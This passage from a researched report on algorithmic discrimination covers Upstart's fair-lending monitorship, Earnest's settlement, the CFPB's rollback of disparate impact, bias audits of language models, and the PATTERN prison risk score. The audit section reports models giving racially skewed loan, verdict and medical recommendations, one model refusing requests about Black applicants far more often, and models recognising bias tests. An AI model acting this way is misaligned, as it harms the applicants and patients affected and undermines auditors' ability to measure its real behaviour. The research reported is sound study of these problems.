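Neither college nor debt alone helps predict a borrower's group, because group B makes up 100 of the 200 people in every row and every column. Using both identifies the group correctly 90% of the time. A model built from decision trees can find such a combination by splitting borrowers first by college and then by debt.

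The random forest could also combine inputs, so its low score is some evidence against a strong hidden proxy. But it may have combined them differently from Upstart's model. The monitor concluded that it could not rule out proxies inside Upstart's model, and suggested that the company weigh this risk against the benefits of a hard-to-interpret model.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

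A model with no close proxies can still have a disparate impact. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the lender does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less harm. The monitor followed these steps but did not decide whether Upstart had broken the law.

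For the first step, the monitor looked for impact ratios below 0.90 that were also statistically significant. This is stricter than the four-fifths rule used in hiring. Relman Colfax argued that a stricter threshold suits an automated model because engineers can build alternatives and measure their effects fairly precisely. A threshold also prevents small side effects from blocking a large improvement. Without one, a new model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 could be ruled out because it lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

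Black applicants were the only group the monitor tested that had a ratio below 0.90, both in early 2021 and a year later. The public reports do not give the exact ratios. The monitor did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness because the factors lenders use to measure it may have less discriminatory substitutes. Differences in interest rates did not exceed the monitor's threshold for prices.

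The monitor assumed, without testing, that Upstart could meet the second step by showing that its model predicted default and early repayment accurately. For the third step, it trained many versions of the model, leaving out different inputs and changing the settings that control training. It ruled out any version that created a significant disparity for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. It also had to decide how much accuracy Upstart could reasonably be expected to give up.

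Upstart measures its model's accuracy with a confidential error score. The company divides its data into equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until the model has been tested on every fold. The scores vary from fold to fold, so their average is uncertain. Using five folds, the monitor estimated the standard error of the average at 10 points. In similar data, the average would have a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure and a 95% chance of falling within 20. The monitor considered an alternative model accurate enough if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than the current model's.

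Two alternatives stood out.

| Compared with Upstart's current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Models 2 and 4 would both have raised approval rates for Black applicants. Model 4 would have brought every tested group's impact ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was outside the 10-point band. The monitor preferred Model 2, which gave the largest improvement for Black applicants within the band.

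The profit figures probably overstate the loss, because the monitor calculated them by assuming that the current model's predictions were exactly right, which makes any departure from them look costly. But all three models appeared to predict too many defaults. Upstart would have earned more in fees from the extra loans, while its banks and investors would have borne the risk of lower returns. When the monitor considered default but not early repayment, Model 2 performed almost identically to the current model. Model 4 missed more of the people who defaulted but wrongly flagged fewer of those who repaid.

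The monitor also tested whether small differences in accuracy last. It trained a different pair of models on about four years of loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better than the other model in two of five subsets.

This test supports the monitor's case only weakly. Relman Colfax used a simplified model because Upstart's full model had also been trained on the later loans. The firm chose which inputs to remove using data up to early 2021, so the alternative benefited from information about the test period. The test covered loans from a single quarter and no applicants whom Upstart had refused.

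Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The monitor asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on its new models.

### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart rejected the 10-point band. It compares two models on the same folds and looks at the difference between them in each fold. Some invented scores show why this gives a different answer.

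| Fold | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of 10 points, so under the monitor's rule the alternative, at 1,005, is close enough. But the alternative is worse in every fold, by an average of 5 points with a standard error of about 0.4, so Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate.

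Upstart is right that most of the variation between folds has no bearing on which model is better, because a fold with many unusual borrowers makes both models less accurate. The company also argued that it depends more on accuracy than a bank does, because it has to attract money from lenders and investors who are sensitive to small errors.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, replied that a real difference in accuracy can be too small to matter. Some lenders accept a model whose accuracy falls by up to 5% on a common measure when they test it on later data, and they apply the same tolerance to fairer alternatives. Upstart had chosen its current model knowing that its error might turn out 10 points higher than expected, so the monitor thought Upstart would struggle to argue that an alternative within that range failed to meet its needs. Engineers also build the current model to do well on the chosen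 measure, so fairer versions usually score slightly worse. The monitor warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that its testing may become "window-dressing".

The monitor's objection to strict equality is persuasive, but its band is a poor measure of what matters to a business. The band narrows as testing increases. With 15 folds it would have been about 5 points, which Model 2 would barely have met, although the cost of using Model 2 would have been the same. A limit based on money lost or loans wrongly made would avoid this problem but would require better profit estimates than the monitor had. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not check this claim.

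Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, later developed a method for simple linear models that either finds a fairer model within set limits on accuracy or proves that none exists. The monitor's search could not prove that no fairer model existed, because it tried only some versions of a much more complex model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argued that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work and that the law must also rely on a standard of reasonableness, which is roughly the point on which Upstart and the monitor could not agree.

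A search can also find improvements that aren't real. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall (2024) call this "d-hacking", by analogy with researchers who run many analyses and report only the significant ones. Suppose a lender tests 100 models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.85, and chance shifts each measured ratio by about 0.02. If these errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.90. The lender could report that result in good faith, but measuring the model again on new applicants would show a ratio of about 0.85. Chance would have shifted the ratios less in the monitor's sample of 100,000 applicants than in a small one.

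Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every update, uses the 0.90 threshold and screens inputs for proxies. It also developed a newer technique to search for less discriminatory models, which uses a second model to detect disparities and help reduce them. Because of the expense, it planned to use this technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without any public evidence that Upstart had put a less discriminatory model into use.

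### Earnest's settlement in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts attorney general investigated Earnest and announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company on 10 July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

The main allegation about school data concerned Earnest's model for refinancing student loans. Until September 2017, the model gave applicants points based partly on their college's cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often its former students default on their loans. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. The office did not publish the size of the difference, so outsiders cannot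 compare it with the monitor's thresholds or tell how much of it the default rate caused.

Earnest's early model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights staff chose by judgement. Until 2018, staff could also overrule it, for instance by offering better terms to someone with a job at a leading law firm. The state alleged that Earnest later designed a model for new student loans partly to copy these decisions. The new model could therefore have reproduced any bias in them.

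The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Some refused applicants received the wrong explanation because staff had to pick reasons from a menu that sometimes left out education factors. An applicant who scored lower because of her college might never have found out. Under another rule, in use until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident with a green card.

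Under the settlement, Earnest may not use cohort default rates or school rankings in its models. It must test its models every year, keep records of their data and results, and report to the state for several years. The ban is simpler to enforce than Upstart's adjustment of graduates' incomes, but it covers only two inputs, and other information about an applicant's education could convey some of the same information. The annual tests could detect that, but the settlement sets no threshold for a disparity and no rule for choosing between a more accurate model and a fairer one, which Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how to do.

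### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The monitor had based its work on what a court might require under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and Massachusetts also relied partly on that law. The federal government has since rejected their reading of it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), adopted the change as proposed and took effect on 21 July 2026.

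The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of ECOA, which bars discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on that law's rule against acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The CFPB reads that phrase as referring to the effects of an action and says ECOA has no similar language.

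Opponents noted that the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a neighbouring section of the Fair Housing Act that has no such phrase. The CFPB answered that this section has an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless unless disparate impact was otherwise illegal, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cited ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which has courts consider how intentional a violation was. That rule suggests that some violations are unintentional, but the CFPB argued that it might refer only to degrees of intent.

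ECOA's history favours the opponents. A 1976 Senate report advised courts and agencies that they could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and regulators took that view for almost 50 years. The CFPB gives this history less weight than the law's text. It also found that only two federal appeals courts had ruled that ECOA covers disparate impact, both without analysing the wording closely, and that two others had merely assumed it.

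The CFPB also fears that the threat of liability makes lenders consider race when they design policies and discourages them from trying new ones. Supporters of the rule add that lenders already have a strong incentive to lend to people who will repay. Opponents reply that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. At Upstart, the monitor used estimated race to compare models, as the CFPB fears, though none of the models used race to assess an applicant. But the monitor also found a disparity and a promising alternative without any evidence that Upstart meant to discriminate.

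The new Regulation B still bars lenders from using a neutral-looking factor as a proxy if they design or apply it to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Using a college's default rate would therefore violate the rule only if the lender intended it to favour or disadvantage such a group. The Massachusetts allegations against Earnest concerned the effect of using default rates.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, has sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the rule. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is one of the firms representing the group. The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB failed to analyse the rule's costs properly and that the Bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity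 Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a guide for consumer lawyers that strongly criticises the change. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA itself, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans that are secured by a home or used to buy or improve one. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot undo the Supreme Court's ruling that the Act allows these claims. The Act doesn't cover most consumer loans and student loans, so claims about them now depend mainly on state law. Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, but not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states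 with strong protections, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

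## Language models tested with matched loan, court and patient files

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Its developer then tunes it to follow instructions, and the result can run a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Upstart's model estimates two outcomes from a fixed set of inputs, whereas a language model can read a whole loan file, police report or set of medical notes and recommend a decision, even if nobody trained it on that kind of record. Its biases can therefore come from text that has nothing to do with lending or medicine. Researchers look for these biases by editing the files they give the model.

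### How a matched-file test works

A matched-file test changes one detail about the person in a case file, keeps the rest the same and compares the model's decisions. The detail may be a stated race, a name, a dialect or an income. Economists earlier used the method on employers, sending them identical résumés under different names.

A researcher might submit each of 100 loan applications to a model twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans.

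| Model's decisions on the two versions | Files |
|---|---|
| Approved both | 70 |
| Approved only the version with the white name | 12 |
| Approved only the version with the Black name | 4 |
| Refused both | 14 |

Of the same 100 applications, the model approves 82 under white names and 74 under Black names, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 16 files on which the decisions differ, 12 approved only under the white name and 4 only under the Black name. If names had no effect, each of those differences would be equally likely to go either way, and McNemar's test shows that chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so 100 files are too few to rule chance out. The impact ratio is 74/82, or 0.90, so a model can pass the four-fifths rule even when the name alone causes the whole gap.

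Language models often choose words partly at random, so an unchanged file may get a different decision the second time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeats. Someone who only counts how often decisions differ between matched files will mistake this noise for bias. But random changes go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out when decision rates are compared between groups.

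A matched-file test mainly tests for disparate treatment. It needs no data on what later happened to people, so it avoids the problem of selective labels. But it cannot show whether the recommendations were right, what staff would do with them, or whether an ordinary input puts one group at a disadvantage. Impact Pro never received patients' race, so a test that changed only race would have found nothing wrong with it.

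### Results from earlier models

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA records and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce the chance of approval as much.

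The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 percentage points. On a $334,000 loan, a Black borrower would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a white borrower with the same finances. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all available by April 2024. All eight suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and five approved fewer of them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the requests about Black applicants but nearly all of those about white applicants.

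Indirect signals of race had smaller effects. When applications signaled race through names instead of stating it, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 1.3 points less often and suggested rates 0.10 points higher. For comparison, Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained gap of 1 to 2 points in real lenders' refusal rates. Changing the applicant's city from the one with the state's smallest Black population share to the one with the largest raised the suggested rate by 0.06 points.

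Bowen and colleagues also checked whether race gave the model useful information about risk, using 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores and repayment records. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates showed no racial gap among borrowers with similar credit risk when race was left out of the file, but it suggested higher rates for Black borrowers when race was included. The sample contains no refused applicants, so it provides little evidence about riskier loans.

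The best-known test in criminal justice compared dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They matched 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions, pairing "I be so happy" with "I am so happy", for example. They also used 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect, because people who speak different dialects often talk about different things.

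The researchers gave the models a hypothetical trial in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for defendants who used African American English and 62.1% for those who used standard English. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death. They chose death for 27.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court would decide a case on a single remark, so these figures do not predict real verdicts, but they show that dialect can affect a judgement to which it is irrelevant. Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern, which suggests that the models were reacting to more than unusual grammar.

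The main medical test covered more traits than race. Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Their paper, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

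The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The models more often recommended CT and MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients. The results for Black patients differ from the usual pattern of undertreatment, but unnecessary procedures can also do harm.

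### How open prejudice can disappear while dialect still matters

A language model learns which words tend to appear together, so if people on the internet often mock African American English or quote it alongside insults, the model can learn to link the dialect with negative traits. To measure this, Hofmann and colleagues put a tweet, in either the dialect or standard English, into an unfinished sentence about the kind of person who would say it, then recorded the probability the model gave to each next word. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the standard version and 4% after the dialect version, the dialect has doubled the model's association with laziness, even though the prompt never mentions race.

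Developers filter openly racist text out of the training data. Many then use human feedback, training the model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Raters can easily spot an insult about Black people, but they are much less likely to notice that a model rates one speaker as less trustworthy than another, because they would have to compare two answers. Hofmann and colleagues found that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

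Researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. When the prompt named African Americans, the words the models most associated with them scored 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt only used African American English, the scores were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Larger models understood the dialect better than smaller ones but showed stronger negative associations with it.

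### Tests of newer models

The gaps linked to names have mostly disappeared in recent tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 basic files for each of three tasks (hiring, lending and emergency triage) and put 40 names on every file. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white names and other groups' names showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The least precise comparisons could have missed effects smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

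Young and Matthews reached a similar result for pain treatment, in which US doctors have historically given minority patients less medication. In November 2026 they tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the new open model Beam, on 56 cases. They stated patients' race and sex directly or signalled them through names. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings ruled out a difference larger than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioid decisions was weaker, and one part of the study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

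In hiring, the racial gap has sometimes reversed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested 14 models, reports that GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards either showed no gap or favoured Black applicants by up to 3 points.

Dialect still has a large effect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. The models were about 3 percentage points more likely to call someone hireable if the person had a Black name, but about 31 points less likely if the text was in African American English. All 19 models showed this dialect penalty, and 16 also rated speakers of African American English as less intelligent. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily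 see, and have overcorrected it in hiring, but this is a hypothesis because he did not examine how the companies trained their models. He used only 35 pairs of texts and did not ask for criminal verdicts, so the size of any remaining gap in court decisions is unknown.

An auditor who uses only one signal to indicate race can reach the wrong conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect and explicit statements of race. In 32% of the race comparisons, a test using one signal pointed in a different direction from the majority of signals.

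Neighbourhood can also strongly affect decisions, at least in small models. For *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They kept each applicant's finances the same but replaced the area's details with those of a mostly white area in the same region with similar incomes. Three of the four models refused significantly more applications when given the original area details. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original details and 34.0% with those of the white areas.

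The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it usually listed more reasons for the version from the minority area. Refused applicants use those reasons to decide what to fix before applying again, so the longer lists could put applicants from minority areas at a disadvantage that comparing approval rates would miss. All four models have between 7 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the study does not show that the best current models have the same fault.

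The most relevant recent test in health care used OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied Omar and colleagues' method to it, with 100 emergency cases and 20 patient descriptions. OpenEvidence's recommendations on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across the descriptions, but it recommended mental health screening three to ten times as often for many marginalised groups as for patients with no description. The progress on race in pain treatment has evidently not extended to every trait or medical decision.

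### Instructions to ignore race

Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. This eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point gap in approvals between white and Black applicants and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Approvals of white applicants hardly changed, so the approval gap closed because the model approved more Black applicants. Telling the model to obey fair lending laws worked less well, reducing the approval gap by about 70% and the rate gap by about 30%.

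Those files stated the applicant's race openly, so it was obvious what the model should disregard. Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions meant to reduce neighbourhood bias. The first told the model to make fair, lawful decisions, the second told it to disregard the make-up of the neighbourhood, and the third told it that it was a fair lending examiner and that using the neighbourhood would be illegal. None reduced the gaps consistently, and some widened them. Across the models, the instructions also increased the disparity in how often a refusal cited the vague reason "other", which an applicant can hardly contest.

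In medicine, instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases with GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. An instruction that works on one model may not work on another, but a hospital or lender can test it on the model it uses with the same matched files.

### Objections to the tests

A name can suggest class as well as race. If a model treats Emily better than Lakisha, it may be because the name Emily is associated with richer families. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class. The objection is weaker for loans, because Bowen and colleagues kept income, debt and credit score the same. A model that rated Lakisha lower because of the class her name suggests would be using that association despite having her actual financial data. Using several names per group also makes it less likely that the result depends on the associations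 of a single name.

Some differences in medical advice may be justified. A doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover, and might screen a group for depression more often if depression is more common in that group. Income is harder to defend as a reason for a scan, since it does not change what the scan would find. According to UCSF, the differences Omar and colleagues found also did not match what doctors would recommend. Even so, a difference in advice does not by itself show which patient got the better advice.

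Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests from their own earlier tests and asked what each was for. The models labelled the request a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time when the candidates' files were identical apart from names that signalled race, but only 2% of the time when the researchers hid the names among candidates of varying quality. The researchers still found no significant gap with the disguised version, so recognition alone does not explain the result. But the disguised version was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty in lending and triage.

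The tests may not resemble real use either. Bowen and colleagues did not expect lenders to hand underwriting to an unmodified chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues told their models what share of the area's residents belonged to minorities, although Fannie Mae's software may not use even a postcode. A real product may also add documents, rules and human checks. Young and Matthews found large differences between models and settings, so they recommend testing each configuration an organisation uses.

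### Documented use

There is little public evidence that language models decide who gets a mortgage. When Bowen's study appeared, National Mortgage News reported in *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions about new loans. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures putting AI adoption among lenders at 38% in 2024, but those figures include other kinds of AI and tasks such as sorting documents. Doctors do use language models to inform care. Tens of thousands in the United States consult OpenEvidence every day, though this does not show how often its answers change what they do.

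The best-documented use of language models in criminal justice is meant to reduce bias. A California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report that omits people's race, names and skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, describe bc2, a program they helped to develop for this purpose. It uses GPT-4.1 to find the narrative in a report and replace those details with neutral labels such as "Victim 3". Prosecutors' offices used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025, and prosecutors still made the charging decisions.

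In a test on police reports from across the country, 3.3% of narratives still contained at least one detail that the law requires prosecutors to hide. Full compliance would still leave clues to race, because the law does not cover addresses, neighbourhoods or hairstyles. The program also removes many of these clues, and doing so eliminated 43.1% of the information about the arrested person's race that remained after the legally required redactions. Walia and colleagues measured how well the program hides race, which does not show whether prosecutors then made fairer decisions.

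## The yearly review of PATTERN, a federal prison risk score

PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) is a points-based score that the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. The First Step Act of 2018 ordered the government to create such a score, test it every year for accuracy and racial disparity, and publish the results. Anyone can therefore look up PATTERN's error rates, whereas outsiders could study COMPAS in Florida only because journalists obtained the records. Four published reviews have led to a corrected version of PATTERN, but it still overstates the general risk of reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones.

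### How the score affects release

The Bureau uses four scoring sheets, two for men and two for women. In each pair, one sheet covers general reoffending and the other covers violent reoffending. General reoffending means any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, but arrests for traffic offences count only if they are for drink-driving. Violent reoffending means a new arrest for an act of violence. The sheets draw on 15 items, some about the past, such as criminal record and history of escapes, and some that can change in prison, such as education, courses completed and breaches of discipline.

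The latest review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), includes the full scoring sheets. On the men's general sheet, age adds from 0 points (over 60) to 35 (under 26), and criminal record adds up to 40. Completing 11 or more courses subtracts 12 points. A total of 5 or less means minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high.

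For example, a 28-year-old man with a fairly long record but no violence, escapes or breaches of discipline would get 28 points for his age and 24 for his record. He would lose 2 for having a high school diploma and 6 for not needing drug treatment. His total of 44 would make him medium risk. Either completing two courses, which takes off 6 points, or turning 30, which takes off 7, would move him to low risk. His final category would be the higher of his general and violent ones, according to *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, a guide from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers.

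*Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains how a prisoner's risk category affects the credits they can earn. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in which they meet the Bureau's conditions. The credits let them move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. People at minimum or low risk earn 15 days instead of 10 if their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row, which adds up to 180 days of credit over 360 days rather than 120.

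People rated medium or high risk earn credits but have to petition the prison warden to use them, and the Bureau approved only 36 of the 304 petitions it received between February 2023 and February 2025. About 25,000 prisoners eligible to earn credits were in those two categories at the end of 2024. The cutoff between low and medium risk therefore matters far more than the other two cutoffs. Even a low rating does not guarantee an earlier move. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the Bureau did not apply all the credits earned towards halfway houses or home confinement for 71% of a group of 29,934 people.

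### What the yearly review tests

Each year the Attorney General must validate the score statistically and compare reoffending among people in the same category, looking for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. The Act requires any disparities to be "reduced to the greatest extent possible". The National Institute of Justice, the Department of Justice's research agency, hires consultants for the review. They test how accurate the score is, whether it changes during custody, and whether it is racially and ethnically neutral.

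The consultants measure accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a person who reoffended had a higher risk score than one who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In the latest review, which covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019, the AUC was between 0.745 and 0.776, depending on the sheet and the length of follow-up. On the men's general sheet, 9.6% of those in the minimum-risk category reoffended within three years, compared with 77.5% of those in the high-risk category. Selective labels are less of a problem here than in lending or bail, because most prisoners are eventually released whatever their score.

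The Act rewards people for reducing their risk, so the score has to be able to fall. Men's general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points between their first and last assessments, and aging accounted for about a third of the drop. Over the same period, 30.5% of men moved to a lower risk category and 3.0% to a higher one. Among men with the same first score, each additional point on the last assessment was associated with 6% higher odds of reoffending. This does not prove that prison courses prevent crime, since the people who complete them may have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

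### Measuring over- and underprediction

A score overpredicts for a group if its members reoffend less often than people in a comparison group with the same score, and underpredicts if they reoffend more often. The reviewers use white prisoners as the comparison group. The percentages below, calculated from the reviewers' counts, show what share of men in each general category reoffended within three years.

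| Category | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 11.8% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 11.8% |
| Low | 32.3% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 19.6% | 56.0% |
| Medium | 63.1% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 53.3% | 77.9% |
| High | 80.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 80.3% | 87.4% |

Black men reoffended less often than white men in every risk category. Native American men rated low risk reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium risk, although a low rating lets people use their credits and a medium one usually does not. Some of the percentages are based on small groups, such as the 34 Native American men rated minimum risk.

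Categories are wide, so two groups in the same category may still have different scores. To compare people with the same number of points, the reviewers fit a logistic regression:

log(odds of reoffending) = a + b × score + c × group

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The variable "group" is 1 for members of the group in question and 0 for white prisoners. If c is zero, people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. If c is negative, the score overpredicts reoffending for the group in question, and if c is positive, it underpredicts it.

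For Black men on the general sheet, the estimated c multiplies the odds of reoffending by 0.71. Suppose half of white men with a certain score reoffend, which makes their odds 1. Black men with the same score then have odds of 0.71, so their chance of reoffending is 0.71 / 1.71, or about 42%. The next table shows the gap for each sheet in percentage points, averaged over all scores. An asterisk marks a gap that was not statistically significant.

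| Compared with white people with the same score | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | −6.6 | −4.3 | −9.3 | +12.5 |
| Women, general | −7.9 | −4.4 | −9.9* | +11.1 |
| Men, violent | +4.9 | +1.3 | −2.1* | +1.4* |
| Women, violent | +1.6 | +0.9* | −3.3* | +2.2* |

The gap for Black men is large enough to move some of them into a different risk category. Each extra point on the men's general sheet raises the odds of reoffending by about 5% or 6%, so an odds ratio of 0.71 equals roughly six or seven points. If the 28-year-old with 44 points is Black, he is about as likely to reoffend as a white man with 37 or 38, who would be classed as low risk. The test shows that the same score corresponds to different odds of reoffending for Black and white men, but not whether the score is too high for Black men or too low for white men.

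These figures are based on rearrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, as the evidence on drug crime suggests, the true overprediction is larger.

COMPAS's flags were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but on PATTERN's general sheet for men, flags are less reliable for Black prisoners and the false positive rate is higher. If medium and high risk both count as flags, the false positive rate is 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. Among flagged men, 66% of Black men and 72% of white men reoffended. Lowering Black men's scores relative to white men's would narrow both gaps, so the mathematical conflict between fairness measures does not justify leaving the scores as they are.

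The violent sheet complicates any correction because it underpredicts for Black men. In the sample, 41.0% of men were at medium or high risk on both sheets, so lowering only their general score would not have moved them below medium risk. Only 7.0% were at medium or high risk on the general sheet but below medium on the violent one.

### Errors found and a new version

The Department of Justice changed the score before any yearly review took place. It published PATTERN in July 2019, invited public comment, and then removed two items over concern about racial disparity. The Bureau of Prisons began using the revised score, version 1.2, in January 2020.

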